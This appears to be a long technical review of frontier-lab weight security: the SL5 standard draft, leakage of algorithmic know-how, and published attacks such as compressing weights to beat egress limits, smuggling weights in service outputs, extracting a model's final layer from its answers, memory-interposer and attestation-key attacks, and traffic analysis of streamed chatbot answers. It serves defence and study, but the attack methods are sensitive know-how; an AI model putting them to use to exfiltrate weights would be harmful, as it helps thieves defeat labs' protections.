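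### A standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, version 0.1, concentrates on things that a lab can't obtain at short notice: shielded buildings, vetted staff and suitable chips. Chipmakers have to include security features before they finalise a design, so labs need to request them years before the chips go on sale.

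The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US agencies and their contractors use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds to it or fills in its blanks. For example, NIST's control on diversity requires an organisation to use varied technology for components it chooses, and the task force fills in that blank with the encryption devices that link a lab's sites. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, with eleven controls for systems and communications and nine for the supply chain. A lab would also need most of the usual controls for high-security systems, and later versions of the draft are to map these.

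Thiergart and colleagues envision a lab that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. The lab works on a network with no outside connection. On it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every system that reads them directly, including training systems. Code must be tested and signed before it runs in an enclave, and programmers may not work there interactively. Research experiments that a model designs and runs take place in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

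Several of the controls deal with separation, encryption and keys:

| Control | What the lab has to do |
|---|---|
| SC-7 | Allow no connection to outside networks |
| SC-7(21) | Keep each weight enclave in one building, with no direct network link to another enclave |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt traffic between accelerators and between sites |
| SC-8(5) | Run enclave traffic that leaves the secured rooms through protected lines, even if it is encrypted |
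| SC-28(3) | Store keys in a part of the accelerator that the host computer cannot read |
| SC-49 | Let the accelerator itself, and not the host, block access to its memory |

Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, is an egress limit. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps the outgoing data rate so that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. At one megabyte per second, copying out a trillion-parameter model of 2.1 TB would take 24 days. At ten kilobytes per second it would take more than six and a half years, but the enclave could then send out only about 2,500 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token. A lab running many AI researchers at once might need more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. They do not specify the limits, and they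 acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output the lab needs.

The draft requires labs to move anything too large for the egress limit, such as a full set of weights, on encrypted disks. A thief who got hold of such a disk would need to smuggle out only its key, which is 32 bytes long and too small for the limit to stop.

Control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one must hold the highest of the task force's five staff clearances. A lab can enforce this by using software that waits for both approvals or by splitting the key. For example, it can generate a random string R as long as the key K, then give R to one custodian and K ⊕ R to the other. The ⊕ operation flips each bit of K where R has a 1. Applying it again with R restores the key, because (K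 ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K. Either string alone looks random and reveals nothing about K. Splitting fails if the custodians collude or if an attacker controls the machine on which they combine the strings.

Control SC-29 requires traffic between a lab's sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that an attacker who finds a bug or backdoor in one must still break the other. Each device must also pass validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. But if all the devices use elliptic-curve key exchange, a CRQC could break them all. None of the 43 controls requires post-quantum or hybrid key exchange, though the draft leaves most choices of algorithm to other frameworks, so a lab could add either without conflicting with the draft. Someone who recorded this traffic and later decrypted it would not get a full set of weights,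 since those travel by disk, but could get code, experimental results and other research data.

### Know-how that leaks through people and documents

The egress limit also does little to protect a lab's unpublished methods, because a good idea may fit into a paragraph. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem, drawing on consultations with 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025. It defines "algorithmic insights" as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements roughly halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months.

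Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, but they can apply it to every model they train afterwards. Ding's files were this kind of know-how.

The report lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 list, and six are new: surveillance from outside the lab, surveillance inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, getting staff to reveal information in conversation, former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. The experts ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that employees may accidentally reveal information at a conference or party, and that internal coding assistants that can read the whole codebase may show a user material that user isn't allowed to see.

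These ratings are not directly comparable with the 2024 ratings. Participants gave yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers totalled and converted to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore reflect how many experts thought an attack was feasible rather than how often it would succeed.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and few machines have all of it. There are five "insight security levels", and compartmentalisation gets stricter from level 2 to level 5. Level 3 adds formal classification of data and an insider-threat programme. At levels 4 and 5, a lab might restrict its researchers' travel and communication and keep them in shielded rooms. A lab does not need the same level for everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

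### Whether a lab can hold out against a determined state

Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

The pessimists can point out that attackers have penetrated US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which have more security experience than any AI lab. They can also cite RAND's scores for network isolation, the most important defence at SL5. RAND gives an OC5 attacker a 60–80% chance of gaining digital access even when the network is isolated. The ratings mostly concern foreign states, and a lab would be in an even weaker position if its own government wanted the weights.

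An attacker who gets into an isolated network must still find the weights and carry terabytes out past an egress limit and several other layers. If each of eight layers had an even chance of stopping an attack and they failed independently, one attempt in 256 would succeed. The true chance of success is higher by an unknown amount, because real layers do not fail independently and one corrupt administrator may be able to open several of them. RAND also defines SL5 more modestly than the lower levels, which it describes as likely to stop the attackers they are meant for. It describes SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

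Even a lab that could not stop an OC5 operation benefits from trying to defend against one. Under RAND's definitions, the most capable states give OC5 priority to only a handful of operations but can run hundreds at OC4. A lab that forces an attacker to spend $1 billion and several years faces fewer attackers, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time one succeeds.

Thiergart and colleagues reduce the problem further by disconnecting the system from the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a capable state. But a lab that sells access to its best model can't disconnect it, so the standard doesn't resolve RAND's concern for that model. The draft lists serious doubts even about disconnected models. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and long-distance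 links may be insecure even with two encryptors. Commercial accelerators also fall short of the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's processor to isolate memory. The makers of such chips also do not promise protection against physical attack.

The optimists who thought SL3 sufficient have less evidence for their view. Nine of the 38 attack vectors (eight according to RAND's text) score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, and SL3 was not designed to counter these vectors. They include placing an agent on the staff and reading a chip's emissions.

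### What isolation costs in research

Experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 security measures that slow researchers down. Some insisted to RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about egress limits, which some considered cheap and very effective and others considered useless and crippling.

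Better tools can resolve part of this dispute. A researcher who can run experiments through a hardened interface often doesn't need to read the weights, so a lab can cut the number of people with direct access without halting their work. Thiergart and colleagues also allow fast, untested code outside the enclaves. Isolation is harder to reconcile with training spread over several sites, which requires a continual exchange of large amounts of data that the ban on direct links between enclaves prevents. The draft tentatively suggests carrying updates between sites on disks once a day, but acknowledges that this kind of training may prove infeasible.

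Experts can only guess how much the security measures would slow research. Their estimates in 2024 varied widely, and the SL5 draft contains none. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and research to be sharper for insights than for weights, since protecting ideas restricts ordinary conversation and the researchers themselves.

The task force proposes that labs prepare the buildings, chips and staff now but accept the full restrictions only when a model warrants them. This spares researchers those restrictions for now and avoids a delay of years later. However, the lab has to recognise the right moment in advance, because isolation can't undo an earlier theft.

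## Laboratory attacks that try to obtain weights or read protected data

Researchers have tested some of the techniques on RAND's list in the laboratory, and their measurements can be compared with the experts' estimates. Most of these experiments start with an attacker who already controls a server or can open its case. They help in judging what protection one defence adds once others have failed, but not how often a real attacker would get that far.

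### Compressing the weights to beat an egress limit

An egress limit protects the weights only because they are large, so a thief has good reason to shrink them first. The time needed to copy them out is:

time = size / (compression ratio × rate)

Compressing a trillion-parameter model's weights 16-fold, from 2.1 TB to 131 GB, cuts the time needed to transfer them at 1 MB per second from 24 days to about 1.5 days. At 10 KB per second, it cuts the time from more than six and a half years to about five months.

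In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model without ruining it. Developers store each weight in fewer bits to make models cheaper to run, but they usually stop at about fourfold compression because chips must compute quickly with the result. A thief can accept a file that is slow to unpack and a model that needs repair afterwards.

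The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical groups. The compressed file needs to store only the codebook and the entry number for each group. They repeated the process on the remaining error up to four times. After unpacking the weights, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text to restore abilities it had lost in compression.

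They tried this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
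| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The smaller model lost less than two points at that level. The larger one lost nine points at only sevenfold compression, but the researchers repaired it with 50 million tokens of text instead of a billion, so the results don't show whether its size or the shorter repair caused the greater loss. On the larger model, their method clearly beat an existing one, AQLM, only at the strongest compression.

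The paper's claim that weights can be compressed up to 100-fold relies on a different measurement. When the researchers compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, the unpacked weights were still close to the originals on average. They did not fully test the resulting model, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. Larger models tended to have smaller errors, which would be bad for frontier labs if the trend continued. But the largest model whose answers they tested has only 1/150 as many parameters as the trillion-parameter example.

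The ratios in the table assume that the lab stores two bytes per weight. If a lab serves its model at half a byte per weight, it has already compressed the weights fourfold, and a thief aiming for 16-fold compression can shrink the file only another fourfold, to the same 131 gigabytes. A lab should therefore set its egress limit by the size of the smallest useful version of the model. For copying 131 gigabytes to take a year, the lab would have to cap output at about four kilobytes, or roughly a thousand tokens of text, per second.

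#### Smuggling weights out in a public service's answers

A lab that sells access to its model can't cap output that tightly. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who controls the servers of a public service and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to fake accounts. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB), 200,000 fake accounts receiving ten pages of text a day each, and room for hidden data in a tenth of the output. The intruder then gets out 600 megabytes a day:

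240,000 bits × 200,000 accounts × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits per day

Stealing the full weights would take an intruder 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.999 raised to the number of days, which is about 0.2% without compression and 83% with it.

The type of content the service sends matters even more. Sending each user one image per day increases the traffic 51-fold, which cuts the time needed to steal the uncompressed weights to 118 days and the compressed weights to less than four. The researchers therefore suggest keeping a language model's weights on separate servers from those that send out images, speech and video.

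These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model treats the chance of detection as constant regardless of how much the intruder sends, and it leaves out the computation needed for compression on the lab's own machines. Also, 32-fold compression is stronger than any in the table, where the smaller model had already lost eight points at 28-fold.

#### Altering the weights to frustrate a thief

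Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights. Training a model to have less regular weights made them only 3–10% harder to compress.

Another defence scrambles the weights at intervals without changing what the model computes, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. In the part of the model that relates words to one another, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, matter only through the product W_QᵀW_K. The lab can pick any invertible matrix O and replace W_K with OW_K and W_Q with O⁻ᵀW_Q. The product stays the same because O⁻¹ and O cancel:

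(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(OW_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹OW_K = W_QᵀW_K

But a thief can also calculate the product and use it to put the pieces into a standard form. The researchers made one scrambled layer usable again with a few dozen training steps. Restoring a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief.

The researchers favour a watermark, which helps to trace a theft but doesn't prevent it. The lab slightly changes some weights to encode 128 bits that record when and where it made that copy. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the lab can tell which server it came from. Computing the mark takes a tenth of a second. The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but repairing a compressed model took up to a billion, and the researchers didn't test a thief who tries to remove the mark. The lab also can't read the mark without obtaining the stolen weights, which an intelligence service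 would be unlikely to publish.

### Calculating parameters from a model's answers

Someone with no access to a lab's machines can still send questions to its model and calculate a few of its parameters from the answers. This is possible because the last step of a language model is a simple multiplication. The earlier layers turn a prompt p into a list of h numbers, written g(p). The model multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in its vocabulary. That gives each possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

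f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is typically several thousand. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of W. An attacker can collect score lists for many prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is then h. A standard decomposition of the collected scores also gives W, up to multiplication by an h × h matrix that the scores can't determine.

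Commercial services don't normally return all the scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how to reconstruct them from more limited output, such as the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. For under $20, the attack recovered the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and revealed their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers estimated that recovering that model's final matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. A group led by Matthew Finlayson published a similar method the same month and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

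A rival may find the width useful, but the final matrix is a tiny part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 130,000 and a width of 8,000, it would have 1.04 billion entries, about a thousandth of the parameters in the trillion-parameter example. The method can't simply continue to the layer before it, because that layer's outputs pass through non-linear functions before anyone outside sees them.

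Cryptographers have extracted every parameter from much smaller networks. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2024, a group that included Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, presented such an attack on an image classifier with just over a million parameters. They needed the network's exact numerical outputs, and their method relied on a simpler design than a language model's. A frontier model is also about a million times larger. Brown and colleagues, reviewing earlier work in 2026, mention no exact recovery from a language model beyond its final layer. For now, a competitor with ordinary access gains far more from distillation than from trying to extract weights.

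### How confidential computing protects weights in use

On an ordinary server, the weights are unencrypted while the model runs. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they are an easy target because they stay in large unbroken blocks of the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs, the chip reads them in a predictable order, and they travel from the host computer over unencrypted links. As a defence, the paper proposes disguising how the weights are laid out in memory.

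Other users of the same accelerator may also be a danger. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in the next row and flips bits there. They flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of a graphics processor's memory each program may use. Their program, which had only an ordinary user's rights, could then read and change other programs' memory. They used this access to copy secret keys from an Nvidia library for post-quantum cryptography, as well as language-model weights, and then took over the whole computer.

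They demonstrated this on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. Two cloud companies were renting out cards of this kind with error correction off by default. Nobody had shown such attacks on the type of memory that server accelerators use, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the machines that run frontier models.

Confidential computing relies on a protected area that the chipmaker builds into the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. For a model on Nvidia accelerators, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

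1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. It also calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The accelerator starts in confidential mode, and each stage of its start-up checks and records the next. It then sets up a secure session with its driver inside the virtual machine, according to ACM Queue.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint and its firmware version. The accelerator signs a report of its own with a private key that, Nvidia says, the factory fuses into the chip and no software can read.
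4. The owner of the weights, or a service acting for the owner, checks both reports. It verifies that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the fingerprints match approved software. This is attestation.
5. Only then does the owner release the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

After this, the operator should see only encrypted data outside the chips. Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which is in the same package as the processor, but blocks access to it from outside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the newer Blackwell accelerators also encrypt the links between them. In a protected mode that Nvidia calls Protected PCIe, however, the links between accelerators carry unencrypted data. A reply in *Security issues in Protected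 PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this mode, but adds that equipment for reading Nvidia's proprietary links may be hard to get.

Outsiders have trouble checking the rest of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces it together from scattered documents and experiments, because Nvidia had opened the source code of only one component. The paper offers reasoned guesses about the parts the team couldn't test. The team reported the weaknesses it found to Nvidia.

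The accelerator's protection also depends on the host processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the H100 relies on the processor's TDX or SEV-SNP protection to secure the whole system. An attacker who defeats that protection may therefore obtain the weights without defeating the accelerator's own.

### Attacks that tap a server's memory

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on processors' memory encryption: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the fact that the encryption is deterministic. In simplified form, the processor encrypts a block of data P as

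C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES under the machine's secret key and T depends on the memory address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires. An attacker can't decrypt an unfamiliar block, but can recognise one that has appeared before, and can build a dictionary when there are only a few possible values.

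| Attack | What the device does | Memory type | Cost | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads the traffic | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Reads the traffic | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The WireTap and Battering RAM devices cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that earlier work had put the cost of tapping memory at around $170,000. They built their own device from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

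The Battering RAM device behaves normally while the server starts. Its designers told The Hacker News (2025) that it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls once the attacker flips a switch. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents, and on SGX can read and write protected data at will. The fixes Intel and AMD had already issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, don't stop Battering RAM.

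#### How TEE.fail obtains a signing key

TEE.fail only listens, but it gets hold of the key with which an Intel server vouches for itself. That key signs with an elliptic-curve scheme in which every signature needs a fresh secret number k. To speed up the calculation, the software prepares a table of curve points and then works through k a few bits at a time, using those bits to pick an entry. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and watched which of them came up again, which told them k piece by piece. The private key d follows from one line of algebra:

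d = (s × k − h) / r

The attack needed only one signature, made up of r and s. The attacker knows both, as well as h, the fingerprint of the signed message. The division is modular, meaning it uses remainders.

The researchers could use that key to sign reports for software that ran without any protection, and the checks classed the machine as fully up to date. They also presented a report from an Nvidia accelerator in a different computer as their own. A lab that relied on these checks before releasing the key to its weights would have handed them to an unprotected machine. The researchers demonstrated this with a small language-model service and didn't steal a lab's weights. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that did extract a model's weights, using patterns in ciphertext.

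Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. These processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the operator's software, but it can't hide the signals on the memory wires.

#### The access these attacks need

Someone has to open the server and install the interposer. For TEE.fail, the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, because the device monitors only one of the server's memory channels and the kernel has to direct the target data to that channel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as possible attackers and says the attack leaves no trace.

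The threat from these attacks depends on where the server is. In a lab's own guarded data centre, a thief would have to get past the guards and take over the server's software, and an insider who could do both might have easier ways to copy the weights. When a lab installs its model on a customer's premises, the customer controls the building, the server and the kernel. The attacks are most damaging in that setting, where a lab also has the most reason to want confidential computing.

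#### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but said that their products were never meant to withstand this kind of attack. Intel declined to enter WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws, citing a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses. After the TEE.fail attack extended the listening attack to those newer processors, Intel maintained its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation.

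The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but not with how some customers use the products. Chuang and colleagues broke blockchain services that accepted any machine with a valid report, regardless of its location or owner. They described this as a gap between the threat the chips were designed to resist and the one their users face.

Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the encryption on existing processors, so a fix would require new hardware. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel discontinued the older version partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

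Users can instead check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only individually listed processors. Intel says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. A lab that runs its own hardware can easily make such a list, but its security then depends on the guards and staff at its sites as well as on the chips.

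### A software attack on attestation in 2026

Physical security wouldn't have stopped the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which used only software to extract the deepest attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed its attestation to cope with flaws in old firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed and derives a separate signing key for every firmware version from it. The derivation is a chain of one-way hash functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse:

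seed for version 254 = Hash(seed for version 255), seed for version 253 = Hash(seed for version 254), and so on

Firmware at version 10, for example, receives only the seed for version 10. From that seed, the firmware can compute the keys for older versions but not newer ones. An attacker who breaks into a machine running old firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report that identifies the firmware as new.

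Shen and Qin targeted the root seed, which is enough to compute all the keys. To run their own code on the chip's security processor, they first loaded old firmware and exploited a flaw that AMD had mentioned in 2021 without giving details. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store critical values but had not properly blocked writes to them. The researchers found two independent ways to exploit this and obtain the seed. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version.

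The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but can get both remotely through the server's management tools. A cloud operator's administrator has such control, and an intruder may too. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect its users from both. A list of approved processors doesn't help if the attacker has extracted the seed of a processor on the list. Shen and Qin tested only the Milan generation, so it is unclear whether later ones are vulnerable. They told AMD about the first flaw in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a security brief on the first.

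Confidential computing still blocks many simpler attacks, such as an administrator reading the memory of a rented machine. But these experiments support RAND's decision to combine it with other layers at SL4 and above, and they undercut any plan to release weights solely because a machine presents a valid attestation report.

### What the size and timing of encrypted answers reveal

User logs are also exposed to someone who can't enter any machine and can't break any encryption. Most chatbots stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. The encryption hides the text, but the length of the ciphertext follows from the length of the text:

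size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant

An eavesdropper therefore sees a sequence of sizes and the pauses between them. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of whole answers. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked whether the sequence also reveals the topic of a user's question, even when the service sends several tokens at a time.

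The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version to the model under test 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted traffic. Then they trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. They held back a fifth of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

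The researchers tested the attack on 28 models and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier finds every target conversation with no false alarms. The paper's text reports scores above 98% for 17 models, but its table shows 17 models above 97% and fewer above 98%. The attack scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82–84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71–78%). Packet sizes alone were enough for the attack in most cases.

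#### Whether the attack would work for mass surveillance

An internet provider looking for one topic among millions of conversations would face far more irrelevant traffic than the classifiers did. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could flag 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

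That projection goes well beyond the data. The published figures imply that each test contained about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm in 2,300 is a rate of more than four in 10,000, which is why precision for some models drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half the targets. A test this small could also produce no false alarms even if the true rate were one in 800. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught a fifth of the targets would get more than 60 false alarms for each correct one. The researchers advise a conservative reading.

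Other features of the experiment may make the attack look easier or harder than it is. Real traffic is noisier, and the study covered only one topic and one question per conversation. But classifiers improved with more training data, and an agency could watch the same person for weeks. An eavesdropper who already suspects someone can also tolerate more false alarms than one who scans a whole country.

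#### Defences against traffic analysis

The researchers tested three ways for a provider to disguise its traffic. The figures are for GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked comparatively badly.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Leaves the timing visible |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears less smoothly |
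| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Padding everything to the same size and sending it at a constant rate would hide much more, but use more bandwidth and delay the answers.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences, while several others had declined to do so or never replied. All the measurements of undefended services predate the fixes. The researchers believe random padding probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, though better classifiers could change that.

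Post-quantum key exchange doesn't help here, because it changes how the two sides agree on a key, not the size or timing of the answers. Someone who records a user's traffic today can try to infer its topics immediately and keep the ciphertext in case it becomes readable later. Encryption also doesn't hide that a lab has just moved two terabytes from a training site to a serving site, which may help an eavesdropper decide which recording to keep.

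## How hybrid key exchange works and what has been proved about it

To keep recorded traffic secret, a lab needs to use a key exchange today that a future CRQC could not break. The usual approach is to run the elliptic-curve exchange X25519 alongside ML-KEM, which relies on an unrelated mathematical problem. Both sides derive the session key from the two results together, so an attacker has to break both exchanges.

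### Learning with errors in small numbers

ML-KEM grew out of the learning-with-errors problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find secret numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed number q, meaning only the remainder after division by q counts.

Take q = 97 and the secret pair (2, −1). The owner of the secret picks random coefficients and computes:

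23 × 2 + 61 × (−1) = −15, which is 82 modulo 97

45 × 2 + 12 × (−1) = 78

Anyone who saw the coefficients and the results 82 and 78 could find the secret with school algebra. So the owner adds a small error to each result, here +1 and −1, and publishes:

23x + 61y ≈ 83

45x + 12y ≈ 77

Solving these as if they were exact gives x = 29 and y = 27, far from (2, −1). The algebra multiplies the small errors by large numbers, and the products can take any value modulo 97.

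Attackers can still solve a puzzle this small by guessing. If they know that the secret numbers lie between −2 and 2, they have only 25 pairs to try, and only (2, −1) comes close to both published results. The middle-sized version of ML-KEM has 768 secret numbers in that range, so there are 5⁷⁶⁸ combinations, or about 10⁵³⁷. The best attacks are much faster than guessing because they treat the equations as a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and look for unusually short distances in it. At ML-KEM's size, even these attacks need far more steps than any computer could carry out.

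The noisy equations also let a stranger send the owner a secret bit:

1. The sender combines the equations using small random multipliers, here 1 and −1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the coefficients −22 and 49 and the result 6.
2. The sender adds fresh small errors, which turns the coefficients into −21 and 49 (76 and 49 modulo 97) and the result into 5.
3. To send a 0, the sender leaves the result at 5. To send a 1, the sender adds 48, about half of 97, and gets 53.
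4. The owner puts the secret into the new equation: 2 × 76 − 49 = 103, which is 6 modulo 97. Subtracting 6 from 53 leaves 47, which is close to 48, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the owner would get 5 − 6 = −1, which is close to 0.

An eavesdropper sees every number that the two exchange but can't do the last subtraction without the secret. In general, with a matrix A of coefficients, a secret s, multipliers r and small errors e, e₁ and e₂:

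t = As + e (published by the owner)

u = Aᵀr + e₁ and v = t·r + e₂ + message (sent to the owner)

v − s·u = message + (e·r + e₂ − s·e₁)

Everything in the last bracket is small, so the owner can round it away.

### From noisy equations to ML-KEM

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) replaces each number in the toy example with a polynomial with n = 256 coefficients modulo q = 3,329. The secret consists of k such polynomials, where k is 2, 3 or 4. One combined equation can then hide 256 bits, one per coefficient, instead of the toy example's one.

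Using polynomials also makes A much smaller. With k = 3, A consists of nine polynomials with 2,304 coefficients in total, whereas the matrix for an unstructured problem with 768 unknowns and 768 equations has 589,824 entries. The polynomials' extra algebraic structure makes ML-KEM a structured-lattice scheme, and an attacker might exploit it.

The sizes in this table match those in Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry*. The last column gives the chance that two honest parties end up with different keys because the errors add up.

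| Version | k | Meant to be as hard to break as | Public key | Ciphertext | Chance of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | AES-128 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | 1 in 2¹³⁹ |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | AES-192 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 1 in 2¹⁶⁵ |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | AES-256 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 1 in 2¹⁷⁵ |

Two parties use ML-KEM in three steps:

1. **Key generation.** The first party draws random seeds and expands them into A, the secret s and the errors e. It publishes t = As + e together with the 32-byte seed for A, from which anyone can rebuild the matrix. It keeps s and a further random value z.
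2. **Encapsulation.** The second party picks a random 32-byte message m and hashes it together with a fingerprint of the public key. The hash supplies two things: the shared secret K, and all the randomness needed to encrypt m. The second party encrypts m and sends the ciphertext.
3. **Decapsulation.** The first party decrypts the ciphertext to get m and repeats the hash to get K. It then encrypts m again with the same randomness and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If the two differ, it silently replaces K with a hash of z and the ciphertext.

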